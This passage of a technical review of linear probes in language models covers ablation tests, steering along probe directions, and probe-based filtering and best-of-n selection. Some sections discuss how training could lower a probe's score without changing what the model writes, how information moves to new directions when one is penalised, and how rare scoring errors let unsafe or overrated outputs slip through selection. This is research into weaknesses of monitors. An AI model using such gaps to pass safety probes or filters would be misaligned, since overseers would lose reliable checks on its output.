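Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the computation that produces a probe's score. They approximated part of the network with sparse features, then followed each feature's contribution through the layers to the probe's score and, separately, to the model's preferred next token. This gave two graphs for each prompt, with some features in both. They then removed features that appeared in only one graph or in both, and recorded how the probe's score and the next token changed. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

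| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the probe's score could fall by more than half without any next token changing. A model can represent toxicity without expressing it, as when it reads a report that quotes a toxic message and correctly predicts that the platform "removed" it. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the tokens, and most of the score depended on features that also contributed to the output. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features for truthfulness had almost no effect even on the probe's score.

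The researchers chose the output features because they supported the next token, so it is unsurprising that removing them changed it. The cross-effects are more informative, such as the tokens that stayed the same when the toxicity score fell. But the next token is a narrow measure, and an effect on toxicity might appear only later in the text. The comparison also lacks a control group of random features. The shared toxicity features changed 38% of the tokens, so the two computations are not independent.

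Activations can also affect the output even when a probe finds little in them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, each with its own activation, and computes its answer from an extra classification token. The researchers used activation patching, which copies an activation from one image's run into another's, instead of removing directions.

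In one test, shape A appeared in two images, once alone and once with shape B. The researchers copied the activation of shape A's patch from the two-shape image into the one-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2. Both patches showed the same shape, so the copied activation must have carried some information about the rest of the image. Yet probes could not reliably predict the count from such patches at these layers. In the final layers, probes on the patches exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying the patches' activations no longer changed the model's count. Probes on the classification token also exceeded 90% by the middle layers, although copying that token's activation had an effect only near the end.

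The probes may have done poorly in the middle layers partly because they had to predict the exact count, while the patches seem to have carried only part of it. Copying one patch from an image with three shapes into a version with one shape raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The study covers one network and 20 pairs of artificial images, so it shows that such mismatches can occur but not how common they are.

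### Errors in interpreting an intervention

If removing a direction has no effect, the network may still have access to the information elsewhere. Suppose an embedding stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If the network uses the second copy, its output does not change, and one would wrongly conclude that it does not use y. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) made this argument about grammar in language models.

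In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang (2026) proposes checking an ablation by training a new probe on the ablated activations. Jiang tested this on small sequence models doing tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In one model, the original and new probes both had an accuracy of 1.000. In another, the original probe scored 0.987 and the new one 0.988. The ablation had disabled the old probe without removing the information. This also weakens positive results, where ablation does hurt the model's performance. On the bracket task, removing the direction reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third, although the information was still fully decodable. The network apparently depended on that particular direction, but the test could not show whether it needed the information itself.

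Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to remove directions until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%. One of the single directions had been practically useless for the test because, once Jiang converted the probe's weights from standardised inputs back to the original scale, it captured no more of the activation than a random direction would. Removing it reduced the model's accuracy by 0.02%, while removing the whole subspace eliminated almost all of the accuracy.

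*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) had the same problem with a probe for truth. Removing one direction left truth fully decodable. Removing two to eight directions at layer 32 reduced decodability to about 0.6, but removing directions at layer 24 left it at 0.91 or more. The paper therefore does not interpret the lack of a behavioural effect at either layer.

Removing more directions may not be necessary if the first is chosen well. In the example with h = (y, y), the mean difference points along (1, 1), and removing it leaves nothing. Once the mean difference is gone, the two classes have the same average embedding. Every linear score then has the same average in both classes, so logistic regression fitted to those data finds no useful weights. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared iterative nullspace projection with mean projection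 and with LEACE, which removes linear information while changing the embeddings as little as possible. In two of three cases, random projections hurt the model more than iterative projection did, so the test gave no evidence that the model used the removed information. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE.

Information about a class can remain even when the class averages are equal. If one class has values of −1 and +1 along some axis and the other is always at 0, both average 0, but a nonlinear layer can still separate them. Elazar and colleagues found signs of such recovery in BERT. After they removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The counting network may be a related case. Patching its classification token in the middle layers may have had no effect because the other patches still carried the count, so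 it could be restored to the token.

A positive result can be misleading if the intervention also damages other information. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by removing a property from BERT, then giving it the correct labels for that property and retraining the layer that predicts words. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal must have destroyed something else. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in models with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Spatial information was decodable in the understanding pathway, but its direction overlapped with the dominant components of the activations, and removing it harmed performance broadly.

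### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured these two kinds of error in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the target property as intended, and selectivity is how well it leaves other properties alone. (This is different from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.) Both measures use validation probes trained on different data from the probes that guide the intervention.

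For example, in "The boy with the keys … the door", a model should choose "locks" over "lock", because the subject, "boy", is singular. An intervention might try to make the subject plural in the embedding without changing the number of "keys". Let δ be the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which for two outcomes is just the difference between the probabilities of one of them. Then:

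completeness = 1 − δ(validation probe's output, intended output)

selectivity = 1 − δ(output for the other property after, output before) / m

where m is the largest change possible from the starting point. Suppose that, after the intervention, a validation probe gives a 90% probability that the subject is plural. Completeness is then 0.9. If another probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 80% to 60%, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, and selectivity is 0.75. Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two, which is about 0.82 here. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, and the harmonic mean penalises this.

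All six methods they compared on BERT traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer. Methods that only removed a property were far less reliable than ones that replaced it with its opposite, such as plural for singular. Removal may be harder partly because an English subject is nearly always singular or plural, so embeddings that are neither rarely occur in the network. Linear methods worked better in later layers and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's answers, which is some evidence that the reliability measure is valid.

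*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, and reports perfect completeness for its own method. But the strongest interventions adjust the embedding until one probe changes its prediction, which is itself optimisation against a fixed probe. A separate validation probe can detect changes that mislead only the first probe, but it may share that probe's weaknesses, and the rest of the network may use the embedding differently from both.

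### When causal use matters

Steering a model by adding a direction to its activations can change the output only if later layers respond to that direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied directions that distinguish types of failure in a medical language model. Removing three of them lowered a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect. But accuracy fell by only 0.2 points when the directions were fitted on one half of the data and tested on the other. Adding the directions to the activations did not reliably change the model's behaviour. Ablation results can therefore overfit in the same way as probe accuracy, and a classifier's dependence on a direction is no evidence that the model depends on it.

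A filter that reads finished text through a separate encoder needs only a stable link between the embedding and the concept across the kinds of text it will score. Information the encoder learned incidentally, such as tense in Ravichander and colleagues' networks, can work just as well. The same is true when the score is used to select the best of several samples or to reward a generator through a frozen encoder. The main risk in those cases is that the probe relies on a correlate of the concept, which ablating the encoder would not reveal.

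Whether a filter on the generator's own activations needs to detect features that affect the model's output depends on the filter's purpose. In Palit and colleagues' example of the quoted toxic message, the probe correctly detects toxic text. This is useful for finding toxic content anywhere in a conversation, but it is a false alarm if the goal is to predict whether the model is about to write something toxic.

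Whether the model uses the information that the probe detects also matters when training can change the activations that the probe reads. If the output does not depend on that information, training can change the probe's score without changing the output. Removing the probe-only toxicity features from Gemma-2-2B changed the score but not the output, at least on the next token, and training the model to lower the score could in principle produce a similar change. This would be harder, but still possible, if the output depended on the same features. Fel and colleagues' bird classifier relied on the background, and when training penalised the direction that encoded this information, the information moved to a different direction.

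## Steering with a probe's direction

Researchers can steer a model along a probe's weights w, but the direction that best detects a concept is often poor at producing it, even when the probe detects the right concept and the model uses that information. In most direct comparisons, the mean difference steers better than the probe's weights, although the size of its advantage depends heavily on how researchers set the steering strength.

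### An example with two coordinates

Suppose that activations with and without a concept follow normal distributions with different averages but the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. If δ is the mean difference, the linear score that best separates the classes has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹δ

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. Logistic regression finds the same direction if it has unlimited data of this kind, as Marks and Tegmark prove in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023).

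For example, take δ = (2, 0) and Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. The concept raises the first coordinate by 2 on average and leaves the second unchanged, so the second coordinate alone carries no information about the concept. Yet w is about (5.56, −4.44), which gives the second coordinate almost as much weight as the first.

The second coordinate helps the probe because it shares noise with the first. If both are high, part of the first coordinate's value probably comes from that noise. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first leaves the gap between the class averages at 2 but cuts the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 0.6, so the probe classifies 95% of activations correctly, compared with 84% for a probe that uses δ as its weights.

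The second weight causes a problem for steering. Raising the first coordinate by 2 along w means adding (2, −1.6), which lowers the second coordinate by 1.6 standard deviations. If that coordinate recorded how formal the text is, the steered text might also become less formal. The new activation is also unusual. Steering moves an average activation without the concept from (0, 0) to (2, −1.6), while real activations with the concept centre on (2, 0). Only about 3% of them lie at least as far from that centre, when distance is adjusted for the covariance. Later layers may respond unpredictably to such an activation.

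The example does not prove that δ steers best, because that depends on how the later layers respond. If they measured the concept with the same subtraction as the probe, a push along w would affect them more than an equally long push along δ. The activation statistics don't show how the later layers respond, so researchers have to compare the two directions by experiment. The comparison is unnecessary only when w and δ are parallel. This happens when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, which means that multiplying δ by Σ changes its length but not its direction.

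### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) described the same problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. The pattern for a filter w is proportional to Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance of the data, computed over both classes together.

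If the classes are equally common, Σₕ in the example is [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], and Σₕw is about (7.56, 0), which is parallel to δ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that Σₕw is parallel to δ for the best linear reader in any number of dimensions. The probe's weights are the filter and the mean difference is the pattern.

A large weight on a coordinate therefore does not mean that the concept changes it. The concept can also change a coordinate whose weight is zero. With the same Σ and δ = (2, 1.6), the best probe is w = (2, 0), which gives no weight to the second coordinate even though the concept shifts it by 1.6.

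The mean difference also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples. In the earlier example, where tests moved the embedding by 1 unit and their format moved it by 3, steering along the mean difference (1, 3) would mostly change the format. Converting a filter into a pattern cannot correct for badly matched examples.

### Comparisons with unequal pushes

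Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of steering directions in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They steered LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and steered only the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. They tried several strengths for each kind of direction and kept the best. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far steering moved the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text.

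| Direction | Answers both true and informative | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Steering along the mean difference gained almost three times as much as steering along the probe weights, but it also disturbed the model more than four times as much on unrelated text. Part of its advantage may be that the model tolerated stronger steering in that direction. Li and colleagues observed this tolerance, which is useful in practice but makes the directions harder to compare.

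Marks and Tegmark set the strength by a rule instead. They fitted directions on one set of statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", then steered LLaMA-2 models with them while the models judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. On their scale, an effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model judged false statements true as confidently as it normally did true ones, or judged true statements false as confidently as it normally did false ones.

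| Model and training statements | False to true: probe | False to true: mean difference | True to false: probe | True to false: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 13B, cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 70B, cities | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 70B, cities and their negations | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The gap is large in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the larger model it is much smaller, and it reverses for true statements.

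The scaling rule probably accounts for some of the gap. The researchers scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement would make that direction's own probe score it like the average true one. In the two-coordinate example, this rule adds the full (2, 0) for the mean difference but only (1.22, −0.98) for the probe, because the change in the second coordinate also raises the probe's score. The concept coordinate therefore moves 61% as far. This share is the square of the cosine between w and δ, so it would be 9% at a cosine of 0.3. A larger step along the probe's weights might have worked better.

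Another early paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), reports experiments that instead reflected activations across the plane perpendicular to a probe's weights. Again, the mean-difference direction affected the output most, though the effects were fairly small in the middle layers.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison, covering 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The mean difference and the probe detected concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. But on steering, scored from 0 to 2, the mean difference got 0.239 and the probe 0.098. Both scores are poor, since prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

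In the same benchmark, choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) later argued that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but this does not affect the comparison between the probe and the mean difference. Wu and colleagues also trained a single direction for both detection and steering, combining a detection objective with one that made the steered model more likely to write the example texts. It had an AUROC of 0.938 and a steering score of 0.543. One direction can therefore do both jobs fairly well if its training includes the model's output, which ordinary probe fitting does not.

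### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker addressed the problem of unequal pushes. They also tested directions between the probe and the mean difference, using the family

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction takes full account of the covariance, as the discriminant does. With a very large λ, the covariance hardly matters and the direction approaches δ. In the two-coordinate example, the family is proportional to (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)), so λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), which classifies 92% correctly, and λ = 10 gives (1, −0.07). Real activations have more dimensions than there are labelled examples, so the estimated Σ has no inverse and λ must be above zero.

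They tested 13 values of λ, as well as δ itself, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at one layer slightly before the middle of each model. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per coordinate within a class, because the scale of the activations differs greatly between models. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, the prompt is the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words.

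The researchers compared the directions at equal side effects, which they measured as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They steered with each direction at six strengths and interpolated to estimate its effect at one small, fixed divergence. They set that divergence to the value the mean difference produced at a chosen strength.

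In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading was not the best for steering. The AUROC for reading was highest near λ = τ, at 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The researchers picked the strongest direction on one half of the held-out data and measured it on the other half, to avoid testing a direction on the data used to choose it.

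| Concept and model | λ = τ | Chosen direction | λ = τ, matched texts | Chosen direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

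For truthfulness in the original set-up, the direction near the best probe steered clearly worse than the mean difference, and no direction steered clearly better than it. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% stronger effect than the mean difference. But the researchers had estimated the directions from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they estimated the directions from the steering prompts, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

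Most of the sentiment gain therefore seems to come from measuring the mean difference on the wrong kind of text. In Llama, the mean difference from matched texts had a larger effect than the original and half the side effect. The matched texts are also much shorter, which made the probes slightly less accurate, so this control does not isolate the kind of text. The large gain for truthfulness in Gemma has a different explanation. Removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19, so the intermediate direction looks strong mainly by comparison.

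The separation between reading and steering is much more stable than the sentiment gain. It held in all six cases with matched texts, and in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers repeated the test with the original texts at ten depths in each model. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference hardly steered at all. Across those depths, the sentiment gain appeared at every layer where the mean difference had a real effect, but its size ranged from 23 to 97%.

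Rotating activations towards a direction, instead of adding it, gave the same separation in the four cases where the rotation could reach the fixed side effect. With rotation, an intermediate direction also beat the mean difference for truthfulness, by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. However, the amount of rotation varies between activations, and for the intermediate directions in these two models it was larger on the test questions than on the neutral sentences. Those directions could therefore steer more strongly on the test questions within the same side-effect limit.

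Much of the main result is what we would expect if the model's behaviour responded only to the part of a push that lies along δ. Near the probe end, the cosine between the direction and δ was only 0.25 to 0.46, and at the fixed side effect the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along δ. For truthfulness in Llama, this predicts a relative effect of 0.38 at λ = τ and 0.74 at 10τ, and the measured effects were 0.21 and 0.74. The predictions were too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen and for both concepts in Gemma, so other parts of the push sometimes matter too.

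These results apply to directions computed from a formula. A logistic-regression probe trained on few examples can learn a different direction, especially if the penalty on its weights is weak. The experiments also measured how much steering changed the probabilities of given answers and words, which can change without affecting what the model writes.

The difference between filters and patterns also matters when researchers transfer a direction between models. If a matrix M converts model A's activations into model B's, a steering vector δ becomes Mδ. A probe needs the reverse conversion. If N converts B's activations into A's, the probe's weights w become Nᵀw. Sadeghi and Becker fitted such matrices on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes, while the transferred mean differences had 44 to 93% of the steering effect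 of the target's own. The probe kept more in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the conversions fitted the concept texts poorly, which may account for some of the lost steering effect.

For some concepts, steering may fail along any direction that comes from a probe. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether its final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758. Steering along directions from earlier probes of the same model did not improve its answers. This may be because the activations partly reflect how hard the question is, and changing that signal does not make the question easier. The steering experiments did not test the direction of the probe that scored 0.758.

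### Judging whether steering worked

The probe's own score is not a reliable measure of steering, because a push along w raises that score more than any other push of the same length. This is why Li and colleagues describe it as a single gradient step on the probe's prediction. In the two-coordinate example, with the probe's cutoff halfway between the classes, real activations with the concept score 5.6 on average, while the distorted activation that steering produces, (2, −1.6), scores 12.7.

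Marks and Tegmark scaled each push along a probe's direction so that the same probe would score it as a complete success, but the effects on the 13-billion-parameter model's judgements of false statements ranged from 0.05 to 0.85. Moving the probe to a later layer does not solve this mismatch, because each layer adds its result to the existing activation and the probe can still read the added vector. A better test is to run the finished text through the model again without steering, although the same probe would still reward any correlate it had learned, such as format.

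The labels for the output should therefore come from another source, such as people, a separately trained judge or a check against known answers. Li and colleagues used two fine-tuned GPT-3 models, one to judge whether an answer was true and the other whether it was informative. They needed both because a model can be perfectly truthful by replying "I have no comment" to everything. When they checked the judges against human ratings, the truth judge slightly overestimated truthfulness.

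A judge also has to detect damage to the text. Wu and colleagues asked a language model to rate from 0 to 2 whether the concept was present, whether the reply followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. If the intended concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the user's question scores 0.

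As in ablation tests, researchers need to compare the direction under test with random directions that have the same side effect. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Their direction was the mean difference between questions a model never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the direction.

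A second outcome was how often steering corrected a wrong first answer to a question that the model had answered correctly in another attempt. Steering corrected 11, 3 and 3% of these answers in the three models, while the same control, random directions, corrected 6, 6 and 9%. With only 33 to 71 such questions per model, the data show no advantage for steering over random directions, so the corrections are not evidence that steering helped the models recall facts.

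An effect well above the random level does not show what a direction represents. Marks and Tegmark also computed a mean difference from text unrelated to truth, in which the last word was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely. It still had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the smaller model. They suggest that this worked because truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated in the test statements. Separating the two would require statements that are true but unlikely, or false but likely. Tests should also include both true and false statements, since a push towards "True" improves accuracy on true statements and reduces it on false ones.

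Researchers also need to try a range of strengths. In the TruthfulQA experiments, the share of true and informative answers rose with strength and then fell. In *AxBench*, stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions, and in the earlier layers it eventually made the concept less present too. A comparison at one strength can therefore favour whichever direction is near its best strength. Choosing the best strength on the test data creates a different bias, because it also favours lucky results. Wu and colleagues avoided this by choosing among 14 strengths on half of the instructions and testing on the other half.

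Comparing directions at the same side effect is even fairer, but steering that causes little divergence on neutral sentences may still disturb the task itself. Li and colleagues therefore tried their TruthfulQA directions, unadjusted, on other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which contains real search queries, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, which contains exam-style questions. In both tests, the model ranked given answers instead of writing its own.

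Finally, prompting is a necessary baseline because it is often an easier way to get the same behaviour. On TruthfulQA, the model gave true and informative answers 49.5% of the time when prompted with example questions and answers, and 43.5% of the time when steered using the same amount of data. Doing both gave 51.4%, so steering added 1.9 percentage points to prompting, much less than it added to an unprompted model.

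## Filtering and choosing the best of many samples

A probe can also improve what users receive by selecting from existing outputs. Withholding outputs that score below a threshold, best-of-n sampling and filtering training text are mathematically the same operation, which changes only how often each output is selected.

Filtering and best-of-n can increase an output's frequency only by a limited factor. If a threshold lets through a share q of all outputs, each output that passes becomes 1/q times as common. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, because the output must be among the n samples to be chosen.

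### The gain and its cost

Suppose that the score S and the true quality Q of a generator's outputs are jointly normal with correlation ρ, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Then

Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) ε

where ε is a standard normal variable independent of S. Selection depends only on S, so ε still averages zero among the selected outputs, and their average quality is ρ times their average score. In best-of-n, the average score is Mₙ, the expected maximum of n standard normals, so quality rises by ρMₙ. For n = 16, Mₙ is 1.77. With ρ = 0.8, quality rises by 1.41 standard deviations, and the other 0.35 of the winning score is error.

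A threshold works in the same way. Keeping the top sixteenth of outputs raises the average score by 1.97 and quality by 1.57. Both gains are slightly larger than with best-of-16, because about 36% of batches of 16 contain no output from the top sixteenth.

The cost of selection is usually measured by the KL divergence between the new output distribution and the original one. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given output. If the generator almost never repeats itself, best-of-n makes that output nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs, and the average of log u over them is −1/n, so

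KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Rise in score | Rise in quality (ρ = 0.8) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 5.91 |

At a KL divergence of 1.84, no change to the output distribution could raise the mean of a normally distributed score by more than √(2 × 1.84), or 1.92, standard deviations. Best-of-16 achieves 92% of that. However, it takes a lot of computation, and using 1,000 samples instead of 16 requires more than 60 times as many samples for less than twice the gain.

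The KL formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers treat it as exact. If a generator has two equally likely outputs, for example, best-of-n can at most make it always produce the better one. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when samples rarely repeat. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is less than 0.0005.

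For best-of-n to benefit from a probe, the correlation ρ has to hold among samples for the same prompt. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) reports that a linear classifier on the averaged activations of Llama-3.1-8B distinguished correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems with about 80% accuracy. It proposes a linear scorer for best-of-n on that basis. But a classifier can reach that accuracy partly by recognising hard problems. All solutions to one problem share its difficulty, so a score that measured only difficulty would have a ρ of zero within each prompt and would not improve best-of-n.

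### What changes along with the score

Selecting for a probe's score does not move the embedding in the same direction as steering with the probe's weights. If embeddings are normally distributed with covariance Σ, the average embedding among outputs with a score of s is

average h + Σw (s − average score)/(w·Σw)

Best-of-n therefore moves the average embedding along Σw, by MₙΣw/√(w·Σw). In the earlier two-coordinate example, Σw equals the mean difference, so best-of-16 among outputs without the concept moves the average by (1.06, 0). Selection avoids the side effect of steering along w on the second coordinate because it picks from real outputs, whose embeddings keep the usual relationship between the two coordinates.

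Selection also changes anything else that varies with the score. If longer answers tend to score higher, best-of-n will return longer answers, even if the probe gives no weight to length. Selection cannot repair a probe that has learned the wrong feature, such as the earlier one that relied mainly on format.

### Rare errors and large n

Under the normal model, quality lags behind the score but never falls as n grows. A few large errors can make it fall. Suppose that ρ is 0.8 as before, but an error adds 10 standard deviations to the score of one sample in 10,000. The average gain in quality is 1.41 at n = 16 and 2.35 at n = 1,000. At n = 10,000, about 63% of batches contain at least one such sample, which is then chosen, and the average gain drops to 1.27. The errors lower the overall correlation only from 0.800 to 0.796, so an ordinary test of the probe would miss them.

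How bad this gets depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as quality plus an independent error and considers only outputs that score above a threshold. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that large values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the threshold rises, the average quality of these outputs returns to that of the unfiltered generator, because an extreme score most likely comes from an enormous error on an output of ordinary quality. If very large errors are instead rarer than under any exponential distribution, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit, because an extreme score usually requires both high quality and a large error.

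Keeping the KL divergence low does not rule out this failure. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a generator can reach any average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence by producing hugely overrated outputs a small fraction of the time. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead proposes a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on rare outputs that become much more likely. Best-of-n already has a stricter limit, since it cannot make any output more than n times as likely.

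If an encoder scales all its embeddings to the same length, as many do, a linear probe's score has a maximum and so cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. But errors well below that maximum can still dominate selection, as the errors of 10 standard deviations did above.

The available measurements are fairly reassuring, although they concern full reward models rather than linear probes. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would write it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so best-of-n would never find it. However, a sample of 16,000 will probably miss errors that occur once in 100,000 replies. The distribution of scores is also only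 indirect evidence about errors, and the researchers doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

One can check a probe's accuracy on the top-scoring 1/n of held-out examples, because most winners of best-of-n score in roughly that range. With 2,000 held-out examples, about 125 are in the top sixteenth, which is enough for a rough estimate. Only two are in the top thousandth, which is too few to estimate the probe's accuracy on the outputs selected when n is 1,000 or more.

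Combining a filter with best-of-n can make rare errors much more common. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses systems that discard the samples a safety model rejects and return the highest-reward sample that remains. If 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every safe sample, the system returns an unsafe output with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% at n = 16, 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. This probability depends on whether the unsafe outputs that pass also tend to get the highest rewards, and hardly at all on the filter's average accuracy.

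Wachi and colleagues also prove a bound for selection rules that favour high rewards less strongly. Let C be the average, over selected outputs, of how many times likelier each has become compared with random choice among the outputs that pass. If a share κ of the passing outputs is unsafe, the unsafe share after selection is at most

κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ))

With κ = 1% and C = 2, this is about 11%, whatever the number of samples. For best-of-n, C is about n/2, so the bound quickly becomes useless as n grows. Limiting C also does not reduce the number of unsafe outputs that the filter lets through in the first place.

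### Penalising unfamiliar samples

Another remedy is to lower an output's score when it differs from the outputs on which the scorer is reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) begins by analysing this remedy in a linear model that could describe a probe on a frozen encoder. In this model, embeddings are normally distributed, and the true reward is a weighted sum of an embedding's components in a subspace V. The learned reward has the correct weights inside V but may have any weights outside it.

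If the parts of the score inside and outside V vary independently, best-of-n achieves a share

1/√(1 + r²)

of the gain that the true reward would give, where r is the standard deviation of the score's wrong part divided by that of its correct part. This share is the correlation ρ from the earlier derivation. For example, r = 0.75 gives ρ = 0.8.

The correction subtracts a penalty from each score:

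corrected score = learned reward − λ × distance from V

If λ is large enough, the penalty always outweighs any undeserved reward from outside V. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss compared with perfect selection then stays below a constant. The gain from perfect selection keeps growing with n, so the fraction of that gain that is lost goes to zero.

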